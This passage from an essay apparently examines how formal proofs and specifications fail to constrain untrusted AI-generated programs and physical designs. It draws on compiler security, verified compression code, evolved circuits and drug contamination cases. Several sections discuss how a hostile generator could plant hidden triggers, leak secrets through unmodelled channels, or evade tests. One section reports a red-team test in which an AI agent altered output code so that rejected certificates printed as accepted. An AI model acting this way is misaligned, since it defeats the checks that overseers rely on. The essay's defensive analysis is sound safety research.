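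Memory use can reveal a secret in the same way, and it can also make a program too slow to use. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) explains that Lean changes an array in place as long as nothing else refers to it. A small edit that keeps a second, easily missed reference to the array can make the program much slower without changing any of its answers.

The password checker could also save each guess to a file or send it over the network before returning the right answer. After it returns, the guess and the stored password may still be in memory, where a flaw elsewhere in the application could expose them.

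The limit of 64 letters is a precondition, so the condition $\text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, f(x))$ holds automatically for any longer guess. A verified program could therefore accept every guess of 65 letters. A small trusted wrapper can easily close this gap by rejecting long guesses before they reach the program.

Running time is harder to deal with. In Lean, two functions that return the same result for every input are provably equal, so anything true of one is true of the other. A password checker that stops at the first mismatch is therefore equal to one that always compares every letter, even though the first can leak information about the password through its running time. No theorem about these programs as functions can distinguish them. To prove anything about running time, someone has to represent the program's individual steps and specify how long each takes.

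### Why secrecy is not a property of single runs

Some rules about behaviour apply to one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading a file. They describe a run as a *trace*, a sequence of states, and a rule of this kind as the set $P$ of all traces that obey it. A system with the set of traces $T$ obeys the rule if

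$$T \subseteq P.$$

A single trace outside $P$ is enough to show that the system breaks the rule.

One standard version of secrecy, called *noninterference*, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. You can't tell from one run whether a system meets this requirement, because it depends on what low-clearance users would have observed if the secret commands had been different. Clarkson and Schneider therefore describe such a policy as a set of acceptable systems, each of which is itself a set of traces, and call it a *hyperproperty*. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

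The difference matters whenever a specification leaves a choice. Imagine a program that holds a secret bit $h$ and has to output a bit $o$, with a specification that allows either output. Writing each run as a pair $(h, o)$, the specification allows

$$A = \{(0,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),\ (1,1)\}.$$

Three of the programs that meet it are

$$\text{always print 0: } \{(0,0),\ (1,0)\}$$

$$\text{always print 1: } \{(0,1),\ (1,1)\}$$

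$$\text{print the secret: } \{(0,0),\ (1,1)\}.$$

The program that prints the secret has two possible runs, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The first is also a run of the program that always prints 0, and the second is also a run of the program that always prints 1. So any rule about single runs that permits both harmless programs also permits the leaking one. Adding postconditions of the usual kind can't rule out the leaking program without also ruling out one of the harmless ones.

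Computer scientists call a program a *refinement* of a specification if the specification allows everything the program does. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves every rule about single runs but can break a hyperproperty, which is a rule about the set of all possible runs. In their example, a system chooses unpredictably between printing 0, 1 and the secret. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that they must not depend on the secret. A refinement that always prints the secret violates this policy. This is called the *refinement paradox*. An untrusted generator is free to pick any refinement, so it can pick an insecure one even when the specification as a whole looks secure.

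The owner can avoid the paradox with a requirement that compares pairs of runs. *Observational determinism* is one. If two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same throughout:

$$\text{for all } t, t' \in T, \quad t_0 =_L t'_0 \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'.$$

Here $t_0$ is the first state of the run $t$, $=_L$ means that an outsider with low clearance can't tell two states apart, and $\approx_L$ means the same for two runs. The program that prints the secret fails, because its two runs look alike at the start but end with different outputs. Both harmless programs pass. Refinement can't break this requirement, since removing runs from a system never creates a new pair that disagrees.

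The definition depends heavily on what $\approx_L$ includes. Clarkson and Schneider's version, which follows earlier work by Zdancewic and Myers, allows a program to leak information through whether it ever stops. An owner who also cares about timing has to include time in the states and treat it as something an outsider can observe.

### Correct compilers that break security

Even a generator that isn't hostile can make a program insecure while preserving its answers, and compilers routinely do. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and usually rewrites the code to make it faster. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) examines rewrites that others have formally proved correct but remove protections a programmer put in.

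A well-known example is a function that reads a password, computes a scrambled version of it, overwrites the password in memory with zeros, and returns the scrambled version. Nothing in the function reads the zeros, so writing them is a *dead store*, and the compiler deletes it to save time. The function still returns the same result, but the password stays in memory. GCC, a widely used compiler, does this by default when optimization is on.

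Other optimizations break security in different ways. A programmer might load a secret only after checking that the program has the right privileges. If the compiler predicts that the check will succeed most of the time, it can load the secret before the check and erase it if the check fails. Programmers also sometimes make two branches take equally long to hide which one ran. In one example, both branches do three multiplications and three additions. The compiler detects that one branch calculates the same value three times, so it calculates that value once and multiplies by three, and the branches then take different times.

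Compilers can also exploit cases the language leaves undefined, much as a generator can exploit a failed precondition. C doesn't define what happens when certain calculations produce a number too large to store, so a compiler may assume this never happens and delete the code the programmer wrote to detect it.

D'Silva and colleagues use a game to explain why correctness proofs miss these problems. An analyst picks a run of the compiled program, and the compiler writer has to find a run of the original program that looks the same. The compiler is correct if the writer can always do this. In most proofs, the players can look only at the *source machine*, an idealized computer that matches the definition of the programming language. A function's variables disappear from that machine when the function returns, so the writer wins. On a more realistic machine, their contents stay in memory. An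 analyst who can look there finds the password after the optimized program has run, and the writer has no matching run to offer. The same kind of proof would work with a more detailed model of the machine.

Checking for such leaks can be much harder than checking for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the removal of dead stores was correct. Whether the removal introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. For programs with finitely many states, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Deng and Namjoshi also give an efficient removal procedure that is always safe but sometimes keeps a store it could have deleted, and they prove that for several other transformations, a correct result is also secure.

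Compilers, which have no aims, delete the zeros meant to overwrite the password because storing them doesn't contribute to the answer. A generator that ignored harm might leave them out for the same reason. The baseline $q$ would then already include much of the harm, so the selection harm from leaving the password in memory could be small even though the danger is large.

A hostile generator could still do more damage than an ordinary compiler, because it could choose where to optimize. This may soon matter for compilers themselves. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks, and writes that AI can't yet prove it correct. Even with such a proof, the agents could have made the compiler delete exactly those stores that protect passwords.

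It isn't clear who should prevent such problems. According to *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, compiler developers expect programmers to understand every assumption in the language's definition, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure. Programmers can tell the compiler to keep certain memory operations, but D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers often misuse this feature and that even compilers handle it incorrectly.

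### A compression library with a proof

In April 2026 a software researcher tested how a verified program behaves outside its theorems. The program was lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura reports that it passed the test suite and that its main theorem covers every compression level. For any data $d$ smaller than $2^{30}$ bytes (one gigabyte) and any level $\ell$, the theorem guarantees that

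$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d.$$

Taken alone, this theorem doesn't require any compression. If both functions simply returned their input unchanged, the equation would still hold.

Other theorems in the project might exclude that pair of functions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!), which describes the test, lists DEFLATE among the things that lean-zip's proofs cover. DEFLATE is the compressed data format that zlib uses. A theorem that requires the compressor to produce valid DEFLATE data would rule out returning the input unchanged. But DEFLATE can also store data uncompressed. A compressor that always used this option would produce valid files slightly larger than the originals, and every correct decompressor could read them.

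To exclude that compressor, the owner would need a theorem about the size of the output. The theorem couldn't require every file to shrink, because there are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones. A compressor that shrank every $n$-bit file would have to give two of them the same compressed form, and no decompressor could recover both. The owner could instead require the output to be no larger than that of an existing compressor. The round-trip theorem would hold even if lean-zip compressed badly, though nothing here suggests that it does.

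The researcher removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, along with its optional links to the original C library, and asked an agent based on Claude to find security flaws. He hid the proofs so that the agent wouldn't give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, with tools that detect memory errors. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

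One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory. The computer stores this sum in 64 bits, so if a file asks for $n = 2^{64} - 1$, the sum wraps around:

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23 \;\longrightarrow\; 23.$$

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered this. When the researcher wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

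The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. It used the size stated in the file without comparing it to the file's actual size. A tiny file that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved no theorems about this part, and the ordinary unzip program handles such files without crashing. The missing check also let a file trigger the runtime bug, so a more careful author could have kept lean-zip from triggering either bug.

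The absence of memory errors in the application code is still impressive, especially compared with the C library. The release notes on zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* describe a function in versions 1.2.8 through 1.3.2 that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. But the round-trip theorem only partly explains this absence, because Lean's type system makes many memory errors impossible in any program, whether or not anyone has proved its answers right.

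Like tests of a specification, fuzzing provides little evidence about a program whose author wanted to hide something. The author could make the program misbehave only when its input contains a particular 128-bit value, which a hundred million random inputs would almost certainly never include. Fuzzers do better than random guessing because they detect when an input reaches new code and then try variations of that input. But a program can scramble its input before comparing it with the secret value, so that a nearly correct guess looks the same as any other wrong guess.

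### Hidden behaviour that a theorem permits

Philipp considers this kind of deliberate misbehaviour in the verification system that his AI agents built. Part of the system checks the answers of *solvers*, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. When a solver reports that no way exists, it has to supply a certificate, and a verified checker accepts or rejects it. The theorem about the checker is

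$$\text{accepted} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the conditions cannot all hold}.$$

Like the one-way implication for rotated lists, this theorem restricts the checker in only one direction. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy it, though people would soon notice. A checker that wrongly rejected valid certificates only when a hidden trigger was present would also satisfy it and be much harder to catch. In Philipp's system, only 14 worked examples and a set of benchmarks test whether the checker accepts what it should. The theorem also permits a checker that copies its input to somewhere it shouldn't. The system's automatic checks look for ways to bypass the proof, not for extra outputs.

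Neither program exists. Philipp argues from what the theorem states and what each automatic check examines. His argument shows that such programs would satisfy the theorem, but it gives no evidence that an AI has tried to write one.

Philipp permits wrongful rejections by design, because they can't lead anyone to accept a false claim. That trade-off is reasonable for many uses, but less so if people treat a rejection as informative. Someone who controlled the trigger could decide which companies' products get a certificate of safety, much as Christiano's genies could influence their owner by withholding proofs. The harm from copying depends on the input. A certificate for a confidential security system might reveal how the system works, while one for a public puzzle reveals nothing secret.

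Philipp tested working examples of a related gap, in which the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the code that printed it. In one test, an AI agent playing the attacker altered that code so that a setting on the computer could make it print the accepting verdict for a rejected certificate. The altered checker still passed verification and the existing tests. Philipp's remedy was to prevent agents from changing any file that contains printing code, and to run the checkers with no such settings.

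### Closing the named gaps

An owner can close many of these gaps once somebody has identified them. To stop a checker from wrongly rejecting certificates, Philipp suggests also proving that it accepts every valid one. Its verdict is then fixed for every input, so a hidden trigger cannot change it.

In Lean, a *pure* programming language, a function's type shows whether the function can interact with the outside world, including files and networks. If Philipp's checker were a function from certificates to true or false, and its type didn't allow such interaction, it couldn't copy its input to a file or send it anywhere. The owner would also have to forbid the features that let Lean code call programs written in other languages, because Lean relies on the author's description of what those programs do.

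More detailed specifications can also help, and AI has made it much less work to prove that programs meet them. ImperialViolet notes that the developers of seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. In a recent experiment, the blog's author wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, another compression format. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a table the decompressor uses to decode data. The table has the right size, it has the right number of entries for each symbol, every entry leads to a valid next state, and for each symbol, exactly one entry leads to any given state.

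Even those four properties don't determine the table. They still hold if someone shuffles the entries, and a table of 16 entries has

$$16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$$

possible orders. Only one of them matches the published format. The author also tested the table against three examples from the format's documentation, which would catch most mistakes. A full specification would require the table to equal the one that the documentation defines. That would fix the decompressor's answers but not its speed, and the author's version was ten times slower than the standard one.

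For running time, cryptographers prove that a program is *constant-time*, which usually means that secrets don't affect which instructions it executes or which memory addresses it reads and writes. The password checker can meet this condition by comparing all 64 positions every time and reporting the result only at the end. The proof compares two runs with the same public input and different secrets, and shows that they take the same steps. Being constant-time is a hyperproperty, but Clarkson and Schneider show that methods for proving facts about single runs can be adapted to verify a hyperproperty when a bounded number of runs is enough to expose any violation.

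A proof that source code is constant-time may not hold after compilation, as the balanced branches show, so some tools examine the compiled program. Philipp mentions analyses that explore a compiled program's behaviour up to some limit and report no constant-time violation. He wants solvers to supply certificates partly because the owner can't confirm such a report by looking at it.

seL4's developers went beyond single programs. In 2013 they proved that a suitably configured kernel prevents information from passing between separate parts of a system except where the configuration allows it. An untrusted program running in one part then can't read another part's secrets, even if nobody has verified the program. The proof concerns information that passes through memory and other stored data. It doesn't cover timing.

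### Which machine the proof describes

All these measures deal with observables that somebody thought of. In one sense, the owner can deal with all of them at once. Choose a model $M$ of the machine, and let $\text{obs}_M(f, p, s)$ be everything that an outsider could detect in that model when program $f$ runs on public input $p$ and secret $s$. Then require

$$\text{obs}_M(f, p, s) = \text{obs}_M(f, p, s') \quad \text{for all } p, s, s'.$$

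This covers every leak in the model, including leaks through channels that nobody has named. Clarkson and Schneider make a similar point about hyperproperties, which by definition can express every policy about a system if a set of traces captures everything relevant about it. They don't know whether some systems need a different description.

The condition does not protect against anything the model leaves out. D'Silva and colleagues describe a series of increasingly detailed machines. The source machine has variables but no leftover memory. A model of the processor's instructions includes leftover memory but not the *cache*, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than the rest. An attacker who can tell from the timing whether data was in the cache may be able to work out a secret. D'Silva and colleagues cite an attack that recovered encryption keys this way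 in minutes. A model with a cache and a clock could represent that attack.

If a model $M'$ includes everything an outsider can observe in $M$ and more, a secrecy proof for $M'$ also covers $M$, but the converse need not hold. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit processors that predict which instructions will come next and begin to execute them early. Even when the processor discards this work, it can leave traces in the cache. Code that was constant-time in a model without such predictions could therefore still leak secrets. Analysts have since added the predictions to their models, and Philipp mentions tools that look for leaks from a limited number of steps executed early, and others that check the timing of hardware designs. Most of these models ignore the electricity that real processors use and the heat they give off.

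A hostile generator could exploit an incomplete model much as a hostile prover exploits a flawed checker. It could search for a program that leaks as much as possible through an effect the model omits, while the proof still holds. The generator would need information about the effect, and someone would have to be able to measure it.

The owner can therefore also limit what anyone can measure. Christiano's filter reported the genie's result only at the end of a fixed period. Without that rule, a program that could finish at any of 1,000 distinguishable times could send almost 10 bits per run. If a trusted wrapper holds the answer until a fixed time, the people who receive it learn nothing from the timing. Running the program on a computer with no network connection and erasing the memory afterwards closes other channels without requiring a proof about the program. The owner then has to trust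 the wrapper and the computer's isolation instead.

Fixing every observable would remove the generator's choice entirely, but it would often defeat the purpose of asking for a new program. D'Silva and colleagues say that turning off all optimizations, so that the compiled code follows the source step by step, can make programs about five times slower. Owners often ask an AI to rewrite a program to make it faster. They can't then require its running time to stay the same, but they can require it to depend only on public information.

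## Engineered objects: properties left out of the specification

A proof about a program relies on a machine model that lists everything that can happen in it. Nobody writes such a list for a built object. The specification for a steel bracket may require only that it hold 50 kilograms, but the bracket will also have a melting point, an electrical resistance, a sharp or blunt edge and a rate at which it rusts.

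Let $V_k$ be the valid set of a specification with $k$ conditions, and let $H$ be the set of all objects that would do serious harm in use. The owner wants $V_k \cap H$ to be empty. Each new condition may remove some harmful objects, but an object that meets every condition so far could still be in $H$. It is sometimes possible to prove that no harmful objects remain for a program on a fixed model, but doing so for a physical object would first require knowing everything the object can do.

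### Circuits that used more than their wiring

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a real chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The chip was a grid of small logic cells with functions and connections that software can set. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits, so there were $2^{1800}$ possible designs.

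The task would be easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or outside timing components, and many people thought it couldn't be done without them. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster signal lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each signal, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two signals. The search copied the best configuration unchanged into the next generation and filled the remaining places by recombining and mutating the higher-scoring ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

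The score depended only on the size of the voltage difference, so the specification left open which signal should produce the high voltage. The best circuit gave a high output for 1 kHz around generation 1,100 but a low one by generation 2,800. This reversal would have mattered to an owner who had connected the output to an alarm.

The specification also didn't cover how the circuit should work. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and kept each change that did no damage. This left 32 cells that he couldn't hold constant without affecting the result. Some of them had no path to the output through the chip's wires and logic. Holding one of these cells constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell received its output. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he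 didn't establish which.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During the search the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked throughout that range. Thompson then warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output occasionally flickered to the wrong value.

These dependencies were not always severe. When Thompson loaded the winning configuration onto a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search had fully adapted to the new region.

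Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a later experiment in which a search connected ten transistors through programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. Half of the 20 runs produced one within 1% of that frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them.

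The scoring made this possible in two ways. It sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. It also rewarded any strong output, even noise, because random transistor networks almost never oscillate and the search needed something to improve on.

Whether the radios were valid outputs depends on what counts as the specification. If it was the scoring rule, which they met fairly well, the search had only used its leftover choice. If it was "an oscillator", the high scores were closer to false acceptance. These cases are often hard to tell apart for physical objects, because the written test is usually the most exact statement anyone has of what they want.

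Some of the working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because the instrument gave them a path to ground.

Both searches kept whatever raised the score, including effects that a human designer would have avoided or never considered, but neither was designed to cause failures. A generator designed to make the tone circuit fail on hot days could have looked for a circuit that worked at 31°C and failed badly at 43°C, and Thompson's scoring would not have penalized the failure.

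### Heparin

Human manufacturers have used the same kind of gap, deliberately or by accident. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, usually comes from pig intestines. It is a mixture of chains whose structure varies from one animal to another, and chemists still can't read the full sequence of a chain, so it was hard to specify exactly what a batch should contain. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019), regulators relied mainly on the drug's effect, and assumed a sample was good heparin if it slowed clotting as well as a known control. Suppliers therefore had considerable freedom over its composition.

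In 2007 and 2008 patients received heparin that contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered relative of the drug. The clotting test relied on contamination making a batch too weak to pass, but this contaminant also slows clotting, so the test missed it. The contaminant caused reactions that resembled anaphylaxis, a severe allergic response. Devlin and colleagues put the deaths at more than 100 in North America alone, while *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious adverse events.

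The United States drug standard soon required two further tests, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by the signals their atoms give off in a magnetic field, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates them by how they move in an electric field. The standard later replaced electrophoresis with a more reliable separation method and the clotting test with more specific ones. It also set limits on the size of the chains. One limit is on the ratio of shorter to longer chains, to prevent manufacturers from blending failed batches with good ones.

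Somebody almost certainly added the contaminant on purpose. In *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues (2019) found contaminants in 17 of 19 crude batches and 8 of 12 finished batches of heparin from two companies in China. Such molecules don't occur naturally, so the researchers concluded that someone had deliberately put them into the raw material. This doesn't show that anybody meant to hurt patients. Whoever did it may only have wanted to pass off another substance as heparin, without knowing about the property that made it harmful.

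That property could vary even between contaminated batches. A hospital in Brazil used heparin with about 5% of the contaminant, and its patients had no allergic reactions or sudden drops in blood pressure. Laboratory tests showed that this contaminant no longer activated the blood protein involved in those reactions. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* suggests that the contaminant may have lost some of its sulfate groups in transport or storage. The old clotting test didn't measure that difference.

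### Valsartan

Valsartan, a blood pressure drug, was contaminated without any sign of intent. A manufacturer can make the same molecule by different sequences of reactions, and each sequence can leave different impurities. The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai changed its process in about 2012 or earlier, according to an expert quoted by PharmTech (2020). The new process produced small amounts of N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. Regulators didn't discover this until 2018.

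Routine tests of valsartan and related drugs checked for known impurities. The European Medicines Agency's announcement *Sartan medicines* explains that NDMA had not been identified as an impurity in these drugs before June 2018, so the tests didn't detect it. NDMA forms when dimethylamine reacts with nitrites, usually in acid, and some ways of making these drugs bring the two together.

EMA estimated that, at worst, the impurity NDMA could cause 22 extra cases of cancer over the lifetimes of 100,000 people who took the highest dose of Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan every day for six years. A related impurity, NDEA, could cause another eight in people who took the drug for four years. Both figures are extrapolated from animal studies, and EMA calls the added risk very low compared with the one-in-two lifetime risk of cancer in the EU.

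The agency required manufacturers to review their processes and test for both substances. For NDMA it set a temporary limit of 96 nanograms a day. The highest daily dose of valsartan is 320 milligrams, so the limit for the drug itself was

$$\frac{96 \text{ ng}}{320 \text{ mg}} = 0.3 \text{ parts per million}.$$

For candesartan, a similar drug with a highest dose of 32 milligrams, the same calculation gives 3 parts per million. Because patients take less candesartan, a batch with 1 part per million would pass as candesartan but fail as valsartan. After two years, products had to contain less than 0.03 parts per million.

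The EMA was already investigating three more impurities from the nitrosamine family, which includes NDMA. According to *From Valsartan to Ranitidine*, tests later found nitrosamines in a diabetes drug and in ranitidine, an ulcer drug.

### Ritonavir

The problem with ritonavir, an HIV drug, came from the intended molecule itself, whereas valsartan's came from a second substance. Many molecules can pack together in different ways to form different crystals. These crystal forms, called *polymorphs*, can differ in how easily they dissolve.

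Abbott Laboratories launched ritonavir capsules in 1996, when chemists knew of only one crystal form of the drug. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) recounts how a second, less soluble form appeared inside the capsules in 1998. The specification named the right molecule but left its crystal form open, so physics determined which form appeared. An existing dissolution test caught the problem, but only after the drug had been on sale for two years.

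A ritonavir solution crystallized in the second form if it contained as little as one part per million of that form, so tiny particles were enough to contaminate a factory. For a time, no laboratory that had handled the second form could make the first. An Abbott official said of the second form, "We did not know how to test for it."

Abbott had to withdraw the capsules until it had reformulated them, and lost an estimated $250 million or more in revenue. Bučar and colleagues write that the withdrawal left tens of thousands of AIDS patients without medication. That seems too strong, because The Pink Sheet's *Norvir*, a trade press report, confirms that the liquid form of the drug remained available.

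Chemists later developed a sensitive test for seeds of the second form. According to *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* (Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), the affair spurred more thorough screening of crystal forms by companies and closer scrutiny by regulators. Companies must now set tests and acceptance limits wherever a change of crystal form could affect a drug's safety or effectiveness.

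### What a hostile designer would add

Nobody chose the harm in the valsartan and ritonavir cases, so the baseline $q$ for physical objects may already include a good deal of danger, as it may for compilers that leave passwords in memory.

Suppose that in 2012 the owner had asked an untrusted AI for a cheaper way to make valsartan, with the impurity tests of the time as the specification. Suppose also that one acceptable process in ten would produce as much NDMA as Zhejiang Huahai's did, and that the rest would produce none. (The share is invented for the example.) An indifferent choice would lead to an expected 2.2 extra cancers per 100,000 patients on EMA's assumptions, and the worst choice would lead to 22. The selection harm would be

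$$22 - 2.2 = 19.8 \text{ cases per } 100{,}000.$$

A hostile AI could look for a process with a by-product that is more dangerous than NDMA, or one that takes longer to show its effects. The impurity tests would help it by showing which substances to avoid.

A hostile designer still needs to know something that the owner doesn't. The heparin adulterer only had to know that another substance would pass a clotting test. Predicting a new molecule's long-term effects on patients is much harder, and a generator that can't do this may be unable to find the most harmful molecule that meets the specification. But owners usually ask an AI for designs because they expect it to predict such effects better than they can.

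### Proving that a design is safe

Tegmark's plan for using untrusted programs that come with a proof extends to hardware. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued for building devices that provably meet requirements written by people. If the proof holds, it shouldn't matter who designed the device or why.

The obvious objection is that the proof concerns a mathematical model of the device. Let $B(M)$ be everything that can happen in the model, and let $B(o)$ be everything that the real object can do. The proof shows that

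$$B(M) \subseteq \text{Safe}.$$

To conclude that the object is safe, the owner also needs

$$B(o) \subseteq B(M).$$

This second statement is a claim about the world, so no proof about $M$ can establish it. People have to support it with measurements and experience.

According to Bird and Layzell, the evolved oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance (unintended storage of charge) that anyone expected in the circuits. A proof based on that simulation could have shown that these circuits never produce a signal, even though the real ones did. The simulation of a circuit that depended on the oscilloscope did work, but only after somebody who knew that the oscilloscope mattered had represented it as a resistance.

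A defender of the approach can reply that the model can be inexact as long as it covers everything the object might do. If a resistor's label says 100 ohms, the engineer can prove that the device is safe for every value from 90 to 110. When Layzell's group replaced the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. An engineer who had to prove that the design worked across the full variation between transistors would have rejected it, and rightly so if the frequency was important.

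The owner can also refuse designs for which the model is inaccurate. Thompson explains that conventional engineers make circuits understandable by splitting them into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels. Digital designers avoid connections that stop a chip's cells from behaving like clean logic gates. A program can check a circuit diagram against such rules. It would have rejected Thompson's circuit for its many unclocked loops, without anyone having to understand how the circuit worked.

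Enforcing the design rules is probably the best answer to the objection, but the owner then loses some of the designs that made the search attractive. Thompson's circuit, for example, was small because it used effects that the rules exclude.

Some physical limits apply even to properties that nobody has named. A sealed device that weighs one gram can't release more than one gram of anything. Such limits can be too loose to be useful, though. A 320-milligram dose of valsartan weighs more than three million times EMA's daily limit for the impurity NDMA.

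### How much a better model would have helped

Ritonavir offers a concrete test of whether better models can close the gap. Iuzzolino and colleagues applied present-day crystal structure prediction to the drug. Their software generated possible crystals of ritonavir and calculated how stable each would be. The most stable one matched the form that had ruined the capsules. At 300 kelvin (27°C), its energy was 1.62 kilojoules per mole below that of the form Abbott was using. A lower energy means a less soluble crystal, and the standard formula gives the ratio of the two solubilities as

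$$e^{\Delta G / RT} = e^{1.62/2.49} \approx 1.9,$$

where $\Delta G$ is the difference in energy, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the temperature. The second form should therefore be about half as soluble. Abbott's capsules contained a nearly saturated solution, so roughly half of the drug could have crystallized out.

The researchers conclude that this calculation would probably have averted the crisis. Knowing which crystal to look for makes that conclusion easier to reach, but their argument doesn't depend on hindsight alone, because only one predicted crystal was more stable than the form in use. Abbott could have responded to that one clear warning by running more crystallization experiments. A later screen of about 2,000 experiments did produce the second form.

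The search couldn't rule out every bad crystal. It covered only the most common arrangements with one independent molecule in the crystal's repeating unit. Searching arrangements with two would be very difficult for a molecule as large as ritonavir, and searching those with more than two is currently unfeasible. A known third form of ritonavir has four, so the search couldn't have predicted it. That form is unstable and therefore harmless here, but in other drugs the most stable crystal can have more than one independent molecule. The method also can't reliably predict how quickly a crystal will start to form, or cover all the crystals that incorporate water or another solvent.

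So the model would have revealed the crystal form that caused the damage, but it couldn't have ruled out others. Even a complete list of ritonavir's crystal forms would have covered only one kind of property, and would not have included impurities like the one in valsartan.

### Parts lists, tolerances and type approval

Engineers can build bridges and aircraft without listing every property of them, partly because they specify how to make an object as well as what it should do. A list of permitted materials and parts rules out most of the designs that would meet a purely functional requirement. For example, a request for "something that slows clotting" could be met by almost anything with that effect, but far fewer substances would satisfy an order for heparin from a named supplier, with a spectrum that matches a reference sample.

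Comparing a sample with a reference can also reveal a contaminant that nobody thought to name. NMR checks heparin against 16 characteristic signals, and an unexpected change in any of them is a reason to investigate. Devlin and colleagues warn that many tests adopted after 2008 focus on the one known contaminant and may protect poorly against others. They favor comparing each sample with a library of spectra from good heparin.

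These broad comparisons are less sensitive than a test for a known poison. NMR detects the heparin contaminant down to about 0.5%, or 5,000 parts per million. EMA's temporary limit for NDMA in valsartan was 0.3 parts per million. A method only as sensitive as NMR is to the heparin contaminant could miss NDMA at more than 10,000 times that limit.

A parts list also doesn't fix every property of the parts. Bird and Layzell's transistors were nominally identical, and ritonavir's two crystals contain the same molecule. Engineers handle such variation by setting *tolerances*, which limit how far each property may differ from its stated value. But they can set a tolerance only for a property somebody has named, and before 1998 nobody had a reason to set one for the second crystal form.

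Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding only circuits that worked under all these conditions. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would score badly, even if nobody knew what the peculiarity was. The equivalent for the evolved radios would be a test with the nearby computers switched off.

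Thompson warned that ten chips can't cover every combination of conditions. If a fault appears in 1% of conditions, ten random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A hostile designer who knew the planned tests could evade them all by choosing a design that fails only under conditions between those tested.

*Type approval* extends the results of such tests to mass production. An authority tests examples of a design and then permits the sale of every unit of the same type. This works only if later units are the same. Valsartan stayed the same molecule when its manufacturer changed the process, but the new pills contained an impurity that the old ones may not have contained. An approval therefore has to cover the process too, and any change to it should lead to new tests.

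Ritonavir is a harder case for type approval, since the product changed after two years on the market though nobody had decided to change it. Even a much longer record can be misleading. Bučar and colleagues describe rotigotine, a Parkinson's drug that had been established since the 1980s with no sign of a second crystal form. In 2008 a more stable form appeared in its skin patches as "snow-like crystals". The new form didn't make the drug less effective, but the patches became temporarily unavailable in the United States, and regulators there approved a version that needed no refrigeration only in 2012.

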